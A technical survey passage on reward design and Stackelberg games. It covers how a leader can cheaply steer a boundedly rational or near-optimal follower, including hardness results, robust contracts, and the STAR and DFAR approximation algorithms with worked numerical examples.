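In the travelling salesman proof, the states are cities. Each type will go to the final city for a reasonable price from only one city, and from anywhere else it demands more than the whole spending limit. The leader doesn't know which city that is, so it must guide the follower through all of them, and the cheapest plan follows the shortest route. In the set cover proof, each possible offer persuades only some types, and the leader has a limited number of chances to persuade every type at least once.

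The problem is easy if the leader knows the follower's type. To induce an action, the leader pays what the follower would give up by taking it, $\max_{a'}R_F(s,a')-R_F(s,a)$, plus a tiny amount to break the tie. The leader then faces an ordinary MDP with these payments as costs, and two linear programs find the cheapest way to the target. The same method works for an unknown type if one type on the list needs at least as large a payment as every other type for every action in every state, because offers that persuade this type persuade them all.

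As in the 2008 knapsack proof, the leader knows the price of every task, but here it has to minimize its spending rather than fit the tasks under a cap. This result doesn't settle the uncapped problem that Zhang and Parkes left open, in which the follower looks ahead and the leader attaches bonuses to states.

Savas and colleagues tested the fixed-offer version on a shop selling four products to a customer of one of three types. A mixed-integer program with 112 binary variables found the best discounts in 0.4 seconds. The shop first discounts only product 1, which isn't a priority for any type, and then discounts the other three together, so that the customer's choice reveals the type. The offers in each state are fixed, but each state includes what the customer has already bought, so the shop can still use what it learns.

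A larger test, in which a ride-hailing company steers a driver across 54 districts of Austin, had 937 binary variables, and the computation ran out of memory after six hours. A method that only looks for a local optimum took 26 minutes and found a plan costing at most 1.52 times the minimum.

### A short-sighted follower

Yu and Ho (2022), in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, assume instead that the leader knows the follower's rewards but that the follower plans badly. Their "boundedly rational" follower counts only the rewards it can collect within the next $\tau$ steps. Another version has present bias, giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Yu and Ho show that a leader that mistakes a short-sighted follower for a rational one may earn an arbitrarily small fraction of what it could have. Even when the leader knows the bias, finding the best changes to the rewards within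 a budget is still NP-hard.

To get around this, Yu and Ho replace the follower's all-or-nothing choice with a soft-max rule. The follower takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is how much the follower thinks the action is worth and $\beta$ controls how strongly it favours the better action. The soft-max rule, not the follower's short-sightedness, makes the problem continuous. The leader's payoff now changes smoothly with the bonuses, so an algorithm can improve them in small steps.

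The two-road example from the first section shows the leader's tradeoff (own derivation). With $\beta=3$ and no bonus, the soft-max driver turns left about 5 per cent of the time. A small bonus raises this share, which gives the algorithm a direction in which to adjust the bonus. But the soft-max driver turns left only half the time at a bonus of 1 and needs a bonus of almost 2 to reach 95 per cent, while the real driver turns left at any bonus above 1. A larger $\beta$ describes the driver more accurately, but it makes the payoff nearly flat away from the threshold, so the algorithm can no longer make progress there by small steps.

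The method is not guaranteed to find the best bonuses, or to come within any stated factor of the optimum. Yu and Ho prove that, for a fixed set of bonuses, the soft-max values approach the exact ones exponentially fast as $\beta$ grows. This does not prevent the algorithm from getting stuck at a set of bonuses that no small change improves. In their simulations, a small $\beta$ was enough to get close to the optimum.

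They do get a linear program for a different kind of incentive, which they call an action nudge. The leader makes an offer at the moment of choice and the follower doesn't anticipate later offers, so the leader can calculate in advance how large an offer each change of action requires. The solution to the linear program may split the nudges in one state between several actions, much as the fractional knapsack problem allows part of an item to be taken.

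Yu and Ho also ran an experiment with 300 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who played navigation games in which they could see only nearby rewards. Modified rewards used 73.7 points on average and raised the leader's payoff by 142.9. Nudges used 50.3 and raised it by 119.2. Under modified rewards, the short-sighted model correctly predicted 54 per cent of moves, against 37 per cent for the standard model. Under nudges, the figures were 69 and 46 per cent. The restricted view favoured the short-sighted model, yet that model was still wrong about nearly half the moves under modified rewards. A leader may therefore want a guarantee that doesn't depend on any particular theory of the follower's mistakes.

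### A follower that makes near-optimal choices

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, give such a guarantee for one-shot games. The leader commits to a strategy $x$, which assigns a probability to each of its $m$ actions, and the follower then picks one of its $n$ actions. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The follower may choose any action whose payoff is less than $\delta$ below the best:

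$$\text{BR}_\delta(x)=\Big\{j:\ u_F(x,j)>\max_{j'}u_F(x,j')-\delta\Big\}.$$

The leader assumes the worst and solves

$$\max_x\ \min_{j\in \text{BR}_\delta(x)}u_L(x,j).$$

In the two-road example with $\delta=0.1$, the app would have to offer a bonus of 1.1. Turning right is then exactly 0.1 worse for the driver, so the strict inequality excludes it. If the definition allowed actions exactly $\delta$ below the best, the app would need to offer more than 1.1, and there is no smallest such amount. Gan and colleagues chose the strict inequality because it ensures that an optimal strategy always exists.

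This model covers any cause of error, as long as the error is small. The leader may have misjudged the follower's payoffs, or the follower may have misread the leader's strategy or be unable to work out its best response. In *An Algorithm-to-Contract Framework without Demand Queries* (2025), for example, the follower's own choice is a knapsack problem, so a follower with limited computing power can be expected to settle for a good approximation. The model also covers followers that learn by trial and error. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) credits Lin and Chen with connecting repeated dealings with a learning follower to approximate best responses in a single game.

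*Pure or Unstable* (2026) shows that in almost all games, an optimal strategy that requires the leader to randomize is unstable. If the follower picks an option slightly worse for itself than its best one, the leader can end up with far less than it expected.

If the follower makes no errors and breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader can find its best strategy efficiently. For each of the follower's $n$ actions, a linear program finds the best strategy that makes this action a best response, and the leader keeps the best of the results. If the follower may choose any action whose payoff is within $\delta$ of its best, the leader has to account for a set of possible responses, and there are up to $2^n$ such sets. Gan and colleagues give an exact algorithm that goes through them all. They also prove that, for any constant $\delta$ below 1, computing a strategy within $1/(2n)$ of the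 best robust payoff is NP-hard. This rules out an FPTAS unless P = NP, because an FPTAS could reach that accuracy in polynomial time.

Their proof starts from the exact cover problem: given $3k$ elements and a list of triples, can one choose $k$ triples that contain every element exactly once? The leader has one action per triple. The follower has three kinds of action:

- A safe action is always a best response and gives the leader $1/k$.
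- Each element has an action that gives the leader nothing. It is within $\delta$ of the best unless the triples containing that element have a total probability of about $1/k$.
- Each triple has an action that comes within $\delta$ of the best once the leader plays that triple with more than a negligible probability. It gives the leader exactly that probability.

If an exact cover exists, the leader plays each of its triples with probability $1/k$ and earns $1/k$ whatever the follower does. Otherwise, the leader must either give some element less than its share or make up that share from two or more triples. One of those triples then has a probability of at most about $1/(2k)$, and the follower can hold the leader to roughly that payoff. An algorithm accurate enough to distinguish $1/k$ from $1/(2k)$ would solve exact cover. Because $n$ is greater than $3k$, the same argument rules out any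 error that is a fixed fraction of $1/n$, which is slightly stronger than the stated theorem.

The permitted error in this theorem shrinks as the game grows, so it doesn't say whether a constant error $\epsilon$, such as 0.01, is achievable in polynomial time. Gan and colleagues achieve it in quasi-polynomial time, roughly

$$m^{\ln(2n)/(2\epsilon^2)}.$$

Their algorithm approximates any leader strategy with a small sample of actions. About $\ln(2n)/(2\epsilon^2)$ suitably chosen actions, played with equal weight, give the leader nearly the same payoff as the original strategy against every follower action. The algorithm lists all such samples. Because a small change in strategy can bring a harmful response within $\delta$ of the best, it also uses linear programs to search near each sample for a strategy that keeps harmful responses outside that range. With 100 follower actions and an error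 of 0.1, the exponent in the running time is already 265, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

Gan and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for constant error. That case seems unlikely to be NP-hard, because if it were, their algorithm would give a quasi-polynomial-time solution to every problem in NP.

The hard cases are those where the leader has little influence over the follower. Gan and colleagues measure this influence by the inducibility gap $\Delta$, the largest number such that the leader can make any chosen follower action better than all the others by at least $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is greater than $\delta$, the leader can start from its optimal strategy against an exact follower and mix in, with weight $\delta/\Delta$, the strategy that most strongly favours the intended response. Every other response is then at least $\delta$ worse for the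 follower, and the leader loses at most $\delta/\Delta$, which is 0.1 when $\Delta=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$.

Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) had already studied near-optimal followers in MDPs in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*. Their leader raises or lowers rewards so that the follower avoids certain forbidden actions, and tries to minimize the overall size of the changes. They proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee changes within a factor of $\sqrt{(|S||A|)^{1-p}}$ of the minimum size, for any constant $p$ between 0 and 1. But they give an efficient approximation algorithm for inducing one fixed policy in the same kind of follower. They attribute the hardness to the number of permitted policies, which can be exponential.

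### Contracts: a robust problem with an efficient algorithm

Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, solve a robust contract problem exactly in polynomial time. The leader can't see the follower's action, only its outcome, such as a sale or no sale, and promises a payment for each outcome. Each of the follower's $n$ actions has a cost $c_a$ and leads to the outcomes with known probabilities. If action $a$ brings in $r_a$ on average and the contract pays $p_a$ for it on average, the leader earns $r_a-p_a$ and the follower earns $p_a-c_a$. As in the one-shot games, the follower may take any action that earns it less than $\delta$ below its maximum, and the leader plans for the one that is worst for the leader.

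Suppose that working costs the follower 0.2 and produces a sale worth 1 half the time, while not working costs nothing and never produces a sale. An exact follower works if paid 0.4 per sale, which leaves the leader 0.3 on average. If $\delta=0.05$, working has to be better for the follower than not working by 0.05, so the leader has to pay 0.5 per sale and keeps 0.25 on average (own derivation).

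With more actions, the leader must consider which ones fall within $\delta$ of the best, and this depends on the contract. The algorithm starts by guessing two actions, the follower's best response $a^*$ and the near-best response $a^\delta$ that is worst for the leader. There are only $n^2$ pairs, so it can try them all. For each pair, it maximizes the leader's payoff from $a^\delta$ while requiring that every action $a$ either be at least $\delta$ worse than $a^*$ for the follower or be at least as good as $a^\delta$ for the leader. Let $U_F$ be the follower's payoff from $a^*$ and $U_L$ the leader's payoff from $a^\delta$. The requirement then becomes

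$$p_a\le c_a+U_F-\delta\qquad\text{or}\qquad p_a\le r_a-U_L.$$

A linear program can't contain an "or", and trying every combination of choices would take $2^n$ programs for each pair.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues avoid this by noting that $p_a$ only has to stay below the higher of the two limits. The limit based on the follower's cost is the higher one exactly when

$$U_F+U_L-\delta\ \ge\ r_a-c_a.$$

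The left side is the same for every action. The right side is the total surplus that action $a$ creates, which doesn't depend on the contract. The algorithm can therefore sort the actions by surplus and check each of the $n+1$ intervals where the left side might fall. Within an interval, the cost-based limit applies to every action with a lower surplus and the revenue-based limit to every action with a higher one, so one linear program is enough. (The February 2025 version swaps these two groups in its final program. The assignment used here is this report's own derivation from that version's inequality.) With 50 actions, the algorithm solves 127,500 linear programs in total, whereas trying all combinations would take about $10^{15}$ linear programs for each pair.

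The method works because a payment only moves money from the leader to the follower, so the contract divides the surplus from an action without changing its size. The $n$ comparisons cut the space of contracts along parallel planes into at most $n+1$ slices. In a general Stackelberg game, the leader's strategy can change the two players' payoffs in unrelated ways, so the cuts run in different directions and may produce exponentially many pieces.

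Robustness therefore doesn't by itself make a problem intractable, since the follower behaves the same way in both papers and only the structure of the leader's choices differs. The leader's loss from robustness is also more predictable in contracts. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that the leader loses at most $2\sqrt{\delta}-\delta$, or 0.19 when $\delta=0.01$, whatever the inducibility gap. To achieve this, the leader moves the payment for each outcome a fraction $\sqrt{\delta}$ of the way towards the revenue from that outcome, which gives the follower a stronger interest in the leader's success.

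Other kinds of uncertainty can still make contracts hard to compute. Bacchiocchi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Bernasconi and colleagues that finding the contract with the best worst-case payoff is APX-hard when the leader knows only a set of possible costs for the follower's actions. This means that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee getting closer to the optimum than some constant factor.

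For contracts with several followers, *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within a constant factor of the best payoff. It applies when additional work has diminishing returns and the algorithm can query the reward function. The guarantee holds for every coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint behaviour in which no follower would gain by committing in advance to a fixed action.

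The single-follower contract algorithm doesn't apply directly to reward design with a budget, because a bonus in that setting raises the follower's payoff without lowering the leader's, so the total surplus changes with the bonuses. The follower also chooses among exponentially many policies, too many for an algorithm to try every pair.

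## 2024: an approximation algorithm for stochastic trees

There are too many policies to check one by one, so an efficient algorithm for reward design has to exploit the fact that each policy is made up of separate choices. Ben-Porat and colleagues did this for two classes of decision process, and they describe their algorithms as the first efficient ones for reward design with near-optimal guarantees. One class is the stochastic tree, in which every state except the root has exactly one parent. The follower starts at the root, each action leads at random to one of the current state's children, and the process ends at a leaf.

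They suggest supply chains as an application, since the choice of raw materials affects manufacturing, which affects distribution. A road map is usually not a tree, because roads that split tend to meet again. Treating each history of moves as a separate state turns any map into a tree, but there may be far too many histories. The chain that Zhang and Parkes used in 2008 has 102 states for fifty tasks, while its tree of histories has about $10^{15}$ leaves.

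The rest of the model is as before. The leader posts bonuses on state-action pairs, and the posted bonuses can total at most $B$.

### Knapsack in a tree of depth two

The 2008 chain is not a tree, so it doesn't show that trees are hard. Ben-Porat and colleagues therefore reduce knapsack to the tree case in a different way. The follower moves at random from the root to one of $n$ states, each with probability $1/n$. In state $i$ the follower can take task $i$, which gives it a reward of $-c_i$ and the leader a reward of $v_i$, or leave it, which gives both zero. Then the process ends.

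The follower takes task $i$ only if the bonus for it is at least $c_i$. If the leader pays for a set of tasks $T$, it posts $\sum_{i\in T}c_i$ and earns

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in T}v_i$$

on average. The factor $1/n$ is the same for every set, so the leader's best choice is the best knapsack. The follower will face only one of the tasks, but the leader has to post its bonuses before chance decides which one, and all of them count against the cap. A cap on expected payments would make no difference to the hardness. Each bonus would then use only $1/n$ of its size, which gives the same knapsack problem with the budget divided by $n$ (own derivation).

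Reward design is NP-hard even on a tree only two steps deep. The difficulty comes from randomness. In a tree without it, each policy leads to a single leaf, so the leader only has to compare at most $|S|$ leaves. With randomness, one policy can lead into many branches, and the leader must decide which of them to spend its budget on.

### Why each bonus can be set separately

The natural way to solve a problem on a tree is to start at the leaves and work upwards, combining solutions for small subtrees into solutions for larger ones. This seems difficult in reward design because a bonus near the leaves changes what the actions above it are worth to the follower. The bonus needed at a state might therefore depend on every bonus below it, and the algorithm would then have to keep a separate calculation for each plan it was considering.

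Ben-Porat and colleagues avoid this with an observation about the cheapest bonuses that induce a target policy $\pi$. Under these bonuses, the follower's value in every state is exactly what it was by default:

$$V_s(\pi,R_F+b)=V_s(\pi_0,R_F).$$

The bonuses compensate the follower for what it gives up and leave it no better off. The bonus at a state is therefore just the gap there,

$$g(s,a)=V_s(\pi_0,R_F)-\Big(R_F(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V_{s'}(\pi_0,R_F)\Big),$$

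which contains only default values. The algorithm can compute all the gaps once, before it considers any bonuses.

A small tree shows why this works. A driver can take the motorway, worth 10, or a side road that leads with equal probability to junction X or junction Y. At X, going straight on is worth 9 and driving past a shop is worth 5. At Y, the only way on is worth 7. By default, the driver would go straight on at X, so the side road is worth $(9+7)/2=8$ and the driver takes the motorway. The app is meant to get the driver to take the side road and, at X, to pass the shop.

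The gap at X is $9-5=4$ and the gap at the start is $10-8=2$, so by the observation the total is 6. A bonus of 2 is enough at the start because the bonus of 4 at X raises the value of passing the shop from 5 to 9, which keeps the side road's value at 8. If the driver passed the shop without the bonus at X, the side road would be worth only $(5+7)/2=6$, and the start would need a bonus of 4.

The app can't induce the target for less than 6. The driver won't pass the shop for a bonus below 4, so let the bonus at X be $4+w$, with $w \ge 0$. This makes X worth $9+w$ to the driver and the side road worth $8+w/2$, because the driver reaches X only half the time. The bonus at the start can then fall by $w/2$, but not below zero. The app spends an extra $w$ to save at most $w/2$, so the total is at least $6+w/2$, which is lowest when $w=0$. A bonus at Y is wasteful for the same reason, and a bonus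 on the motorway or on going straight on only makes the target harder to induce.

The same accounting works for any tree. Ben-Porat and colleagues argue by induction from the leaves, and the following version is this report's own derivation. Take any bonuses $b$ that induce $\pi$, and let $W_s$ be the amount by which they raise the follower's value in state $s$ above its default value. This can't be negative, because the follower could always ignore the bonuses and play its default policy. If $a$ is the target action in $s$, then

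$$W_s=b(s,a)-g(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,W_{s'}.$$

Solve this for $b(s,a)$ and add up the results over all the states that the target policy can reach. Each of these states except the root $s_0$ has one parent, so $W_{s'}$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by $p_{s'}$, the probability of moving to $s'$ from its parent. The total is

$$\sum b=\sum g+W_{s_0}+\sum_{s'\ne s_0}(1-p_{s'})\,W_{s'}.$$

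None of the added terms can be negative, so the bonuses must total at least the sum of the gaps. Bonuses equal to the gaps are also sufficient, because they make the target action in each of these states worth exactly as much as the default one and leave the value of every other action unchanged.

The formula also shows that the published observation is worded too strongly, because it refers to "the" minimal implementation of a policy when there can be several. If $p_{s'}=1$, raising the follower's value in $s'$ adds nothing to the total, so the leader can move bonus money from the parent to $s'$ at no extra cost. On the navigation map in the first section, the app's favourite route requires a bonus of 1 at each of two junctions. A single bonus of 2 at the second junction works just as well, but a driver arriving there is then better off than by default. The algorithm still works because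 it needs only one cheapest set of bonuses with the property, and the gaps are such a set.

An extension in the paper's appendix has a more serious problem. Ben-Porat and colleagues allow a unit of bonus to cost more in some states than in others, as when a company finds some kinds of work harder to reward. They multiply each gap by the price in its state and write that the proof is otherwise identical. But the gaps may no longer be the cheapest bonuses (own derivation). Suppose a unit costs the app 10 at the start and 1 at X. The gap bonuses then cost $2\times10+4\times1=24$. Posting 8 at X and nothing at the start also makes the side road worth 10, and it costs only 8. With a budget of 8, the app could induce its target, but the modified algorithm would reject it as unaffordable. Repeating the accounting with prices shows that the gap bonuses remain cheapest if the price in each state is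 at least the price in its parent multiplied by the probability of moving there from the parent. Equal prices meet this condition, as do expected payments, for which the price of a bonus is the probability that the follower collects it.

### How STAR works

Ben-Porat and colleagues build on this observation with an algorithm called STAR (Stochastic Trees principal-Agent Reward shaping). It resembles the table-filling method for knapsack, with one row for each state of the tree.

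STAR first chooses a step size $\varepsilon$ and considers only budgets on the grid $0,\varepsilon,2\varepsilon,\dots$ up to the given budget. It solves the follower's problem without bonuses and computes the gap of every action in every state. Then it works upwards from the leaves, computing $U(s,b)$ for each state $s$ and grid budget $b$. This is the most the leader can earn from $s$ onwards if it spends at most $b$ on $s$ and the subtree below. At a leaf, $U(s,b)$ is zero.

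For a state with children $s_1,\dots,s_k$, STAR considers each action $a$ in turn. If the follower takes $a$ and the leader has $b$ left to spend on the subtrees below, the leader can earn

$$U_a(s,b)=R_L(s,a)+\max_{b_1+\dots+b_k=b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}P(s,a,s_i)\,U(s_i,b_i).$$

The maximum is over all ways of dividing $b$ among the children in grid steps. With two children, STAR tries giving $0,\varepsilon,2\varepsilon,\dots$ to one and the remainder to the other. With more children, it combines the first two children's rows into one, combines the result with the third child's row, and so on. This avoids listing every possible division.

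The leader also has to pay for the action itself. STAR rounds the gap up to the next grid amount, written $\lceil g(s,a)\rceil_\varepsilon$, subtracts it from the budget and picks the best action that the leader can afford:

$$U(s,b)=\max_a\ U_a\big(s,\ b-\lceil g(s,a)\rceil_\varepsilon\big).$$

The default action has a gap of zero, so the leader can always afford it.

Ben-Porat and colleagues describe rounding up in their text and use it in their proof, but their pseudocode rounds down to the largest grid amount that does not exceed the gap. The example below shows that this difference matters.

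Once the table is complete, STAR finds the bonuses by working down from the root. At the root, it looks up which action gave the best result for the whole budget and places a bonus on that action. It then divides the remaining budget among the children according to the table and repeats the process at each child. Each bonus equals the exact gap rather than the rounded amount set aside for it, so the real total is often lower than the budget used in the calculations.

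### The three tasks on two grids

The three tasks from the 2008 section, which cost the follower 10, 20 and 30 and are worth 60, 100 and 120 to the leader, give a tree of 10 states: a root, three task states and six leaves. The budget is 50. With a grid of 10, STAR computes these values:

| State | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task one | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
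| Task two | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Task three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Root | 0 | 20 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 60 | 73.3 |

Each task's row jumps once the budget covers the task's gap. The root has no gap, so its row depends only on how the leader divides the budget among the three states below. For a budget of 50, the best division gives nothing to task one, 20 to task two and 30 to task three. The leader earns $(100+120)/3\approx73.3$, which is the optimal 220 divided by three. STAR then works down the tree and sets bonuses of 20 and 30, which use the whole budget. Rounding causes no loss here because every gap is a multiple of 10.

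With a grid of 15, the gaps of 10, 20 and 30 become 15, 30 and 30:

| State | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task one | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Task two | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Task three | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Root | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 73.3 |

The largest grid amount within a budget of 50 is 45. Tasks two and three now appear to require 60, so STAR chooses tasks one and three, and the leader earns 60 instead of 73.3. STAR allocates the exact gaps of 10 and 30, which leaves 10 of the real budget unused.

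If the leader runs STAR with a nominal budget of 60, it gets tasks two and three, and the bonuses add up to only 50. The leader could therefore afford the optimum, which seemed too expensive only because of rounding. A sensible leader would extract the bonuses for several nominal budgets and keep the best set whose exact total it can pay. The table already contains the information needed to do this, but the result isn't guaranteed to be close to the optimum.

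Rounding down, as in the printed pseudocode, would turn the gaps into 0, 15 and 30. The three tasks together would appear to cost 45, but STAR would post their exact gaps, which total 60. The leader would overspend by 10, and the table would not show it. If STAR rounds up, it never exceeds its budget.

Rounding down is useful if the follower is willing to help. In another extension, Ben-Porat and colleagues consider a follower that gives up as much as $\delta$ of its own value to benefit the leader. STAR then posts the rounded-down bonuses themselves, on a grid of $\delta/|S|$, and the leader gets at least the best payoff possible with a budget of $B$ without spending more than $B$. In the example with a grid of 15, it would post 0, 15 and 30, and the follower would do all three tasks at an average loss of $(10+5+0)/3=5$. In the previous section, by contrast, the leader had to plan for whichever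 of the follower's near-optimal choices was worst for the leader.

### What STAR guarantees

STAR needs a larger budget to make up for the rounding. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that, with a budget of $B+\varepsilon|S|$, its bonuses earn the leader at least as much as the best bonuses totalling $B$, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The proof starts from the best policy for budget $B$. The bonuses needed to induce it add up to the sum of its gaps, which is at most $B$. Rounding adds less than $\varepsilon$ for each state with a bonus, so the rounded total is at most $B+\varepsilon|S|$. STAR's table therefore includes this policy, and STAR picks it or one at least as good for the leader.

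The bound usually allows a larger budget than needed. In the example with a grid of 15, the bound allows $50+15\times10=200$, although only three of the ten states can ever need a bonus and a nominal budget of 60 was enough to reach the optimum. With a budget of 200, STAR would buy all three tasks. The leader would earn 93.3, more than the best possible payoff for 50, but would have to pay 60.

The stated running time is

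$$O\big(|A||S|k(B/\varepsilon)^3\big),$$

where $k$ is the largest number of children of any state. For every state, action and grid budget, STAR has to find the best division among the children, which takes about $k(B/\varepsilon)^2$ steps.

As it stands, this formula grows with the size of the budget, like the running time of the knapsack table. The leader can remove that dependence by choosing the grid in proportion to the budget. With $\varepsilon=\alpha B/|S|$, the extra budget $\varepsilon|S|$ equals $\alpha B$, so STAR needs $(1+\alpha)B$ in total. The ratio $B/\varepsilon$ becomes $|S|/\alpha$, and the running time becomes

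$$O\big(|A||S|k(|S|/\alpha)^3\big),$$

which is polynomial in the size of the tree and in $1/\alpha$, however large the numbers are. If instead every gap is a whole number, a grid of 1 involves no rounding and STAR finds the exact optimum for any whole-number $B$, in time that is polynomial when $B$ is small (own derivation).

The cubic term $(B/\varepsilon)^3$ can be reduced to $(B/\varepsilon)^2$ (own derivation). Combining the children's rows one at a time gives the best division for all grid budgets at once, so STAR needs to combine them only once for each state and action. For a tree with 100 states, two actions, two children per state and $\alpha=0.01$, this lowers the step count given by the formula from about $4\times10^{14}$ to about $4\times10^{10}$. At a billion steps a second, the running time falls from four or five days to 40 seconds.

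A quadratic term is standard for knapsack problems on trees. Kumabe, Maehara and Sin'ya (2018), in *Linear Pseudo-Polynomial Factor Algorithm for Automaton Constrained Tree Knapsack Problem*, trace it to the merging of children's tables and note that it can be too slow in practice, for example with 100 items and a capacity of 100,000. They avoid merging by starting each child's table from the finished table of the previous child. This makes the running time linear in the capacity for a broad class of problems in which one selects nodes of a tree subject to rules about which selections are allowed. Adapting the method to STAR would require a separate proof, because the leader there chooses actions with random outcomes. Ben-Porat and colleagues list faster algorithms for trees as future work. They simulated only their algorithm for deterministic processes, not STAR.

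### Overspending and the alternative

STAR's guarantee is bicriteria, because the leader may have to spend $(1+\alpha)B$ to match the best payoff achievable with a budget of $B$. *Bicriteria Network Design Problems* (Marathe, Ravi and colleagues, 1998) gives the usual definition. When two quantities are to be minimized and the first has a budget, an $(a,b)$-approximation finds a solution whose first quantity is at most $a$ times the budget and whose second is at most $b$ times the minimum achievable within the budget. The paper defines the maximization version in the same way. In this notation, STAR is a $(1+\alpha,1)$-approximation.

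Marathe and colleagues also show that, in their network problems, an algorithm for one version of a problem can be turned into one for the version with the budget and the objective swapped, which also swaps the two factors. In the swapped version of STAR's problem, the leader must reach a required payoff while spending as little as possible. It can read the root's row from left to right and stop at the first budget that reaches this payoff. It then meets its target in full and spends at most $\varepsilon|S|$ more than the minimum (own derivation), so STAR suits a leader that must reach its target but has some room in its budget.

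The guarantee can be worthless to a leader with a firm budget. In the two-road example, the app's budget is 1, exactly the amount it needs. With a grid of 0.3, STAR rounds the gap up to 1.2, which exceeds the budget, so it offers nothing.

This weakness comes from rounding the costs, which is unnecessary for trees. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) studies a single decision-maker that wants the most valuable deterministic policy within a cost limit, and rounds the values instead. For each state and each level of value, the algorithm computes the lowest cost at which the decision-maker can reach that level. Dividing the required value among the possible next states is again a knapsack problem, which the algorithm also solves approximately. Because the costs stay exact, the final policy respects the limit, and it loses only a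 little value. This result settled a question about deterministic policies with a limit on expected cost that had been open for nearly 25 years.

The method works for any cost that can be computed recursively by combining the cost of the current action with the costs of the possible next states, one state at a time. Reward design on a tree has a cost of this kind (own derivation). The cost of inducing a policy from a state onwards is the gap in that state plus the costs for all the children the chosen action can lead to. The decision-maker here is the leader, which in effect chooses the follower's policy and incurs the gaps as costs.

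In the two-road example, a payoff of 1 requires a budget of exactly 1 under this approach, which the app has. In the three-task example, rounding the values down to multiples of 50 gives 50, 100 and 100. Tasks two and three have the highest rounded total within a budget of 50, at 200, and they are also the best choice under the original values. A leader on a stochastic tree can therefore get close to the best payoff in polynomial time without exceeding its budget, although STAR itself doesn't provide this.

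## 2024: an approximation algorithm for deterministic decision processes

Ben-Porat and colleagues have a second algorithm, DFAR (Deterministic Finite horizon principal-Agent Reward shaping), for road maps and other processes that are not trees. It allows a state to have any number of parents, but every action must lead to one known next state, and the process must end within $H$ steps. They suggest robotics and control systems as applications.

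When transitions are deterministic, a policy amounts to a single path from the start. The leader has to choose a path and offer the follower enough reward to take it.

### What goes wrong when roads merge

STAR, the algorithm for trees, divides each state's budget among its children. In a tree, a state receives its budget from its only parent. If two roads lead to the same junction, that junction receives a budget from both earlier junctions, and a single coupon may end up with two different values. Ben-Porat and colleagues give this as their reason for not using STAR here.

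Suppose a side road leads by chance to junction X or junction Y, and both lead on to Z. The best plan for the branch through X may reserve 4 for a coupon at Z, while the best plan for the branch through Y reserves nothing. The app can post only one coupon at Z, so it cannot follow both plans. If both plans reserve 4, STAR sets aside 8 for a coupon that uses only 4.

This conflict arises only if one policy can bring the follower to Z from both sides, which takes chance. On a deterministic map without cycles, the follower enters Z from one side, and the budget assigned by the other parent goes unused. STAR's table therefore still works (own derivation), with the rule

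$$U(s,b)=\max_a\Big[R_L(s,a)+U\big(s',\,b-\lceil g(s,a)\rceil_\varepsilon\big)\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. DFAR takes a different approach.

### Which paths the leader can afford

DFAR relies on a simple test. In a deterministic process without cycles, the leader can induce a path $\pi$ with budget $B$ exactly when the path costs the follower at most $B$ compared with its default:

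$$V(\pi,R_F)\ \ge\ V(\pi_0,R_F)-B.$$

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose that bonuses $b$ totalling at most $B$ induce $\pi$. The follower then likes $\pi$ at least as much as its default path, so

$$V(\pi,R_F)+V(\pi,b)\ \ge\ V(\pi_0,R_F)+V(\pi_0,b)\ \ge\ V(\pi_0,R_F).$$

The follower passes each point on the path once and collects each bonus at most once. Hence $V(\pi,b)\le B$, and the test follows.

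To see that it is sufficient, suppose the leader adds a reward equal to the gap at every step of the path. If $W_t$ is the follower's default value in the $t$-th state, the gap there is $W_t-R_F(s_t,a_t)-W_{t+1}$. When the gaps are summed, the intermediate values cancel and leave $W_0-V(\pi,R_F)$, which is the follower's loss. Each action on the path is now worth as much to the follower as the default action, and no other action has increased in value, so a follower that breaks ties in the leader's favour takes the path.

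The same fact appears in inverse optimization, the study of how little one must change a problem to make a given solution optimal. Bérczi, Mendoza-Cadena and Varga (2022), in *Inverse optimization problems with multiple weight functions*, credit Hajdu with the theorem that the smallest total change that makes a path shortest equals how much longer that path is than the current shortest one. The theorem allows any edge to be lengthened or shortened, so the leader couldn't reduce the total change by also making other roads less attractive.

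Bérczi and colleagues study the case where the same changes must work for several sets of edge lengths, as for a leader facing several types of follower. The simple test fails in this case. Suppose a path has two roads, and one type of driver could save 1 by bypassing the first road while another could save 1 by bypassing the second. Each type loses only 1 by taking the path, but the app has to post a coupon of 1 on each road, for a total of 2 (own derivation).

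### A shortest-path problem with a limit

The test reduces the leader's problem to finding the leader's best path among those that cost the follower at most $B$. This is another form of the weight-constrained shortest path problem, where every edge has a cost and a weight, and the goal is to find the lowest-cost path whose total weight stays within a limit.

To prove that reward design remains NP-hard when transitions are deterministic, Ben-Porat and colleagues translate the constrained shortest path problem into reward design. They set the follower's reward on each edge to the negative of its weight and the leader's reward to the negative of its cost. Without added rewards, the follower takes the lightest path. If the budget equals the weight limit minus the weight of that path, the leader can induce exactly the paths within the limit, and prefers the one with the lowest cost.

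The knapsack chain from 2008 gives another proof, because it has no randomness or cycles and works under a posted cap once the task costs are adjusted. The difficulty there comes from routes that merge, which allow a huge number of paths through a small number of states.

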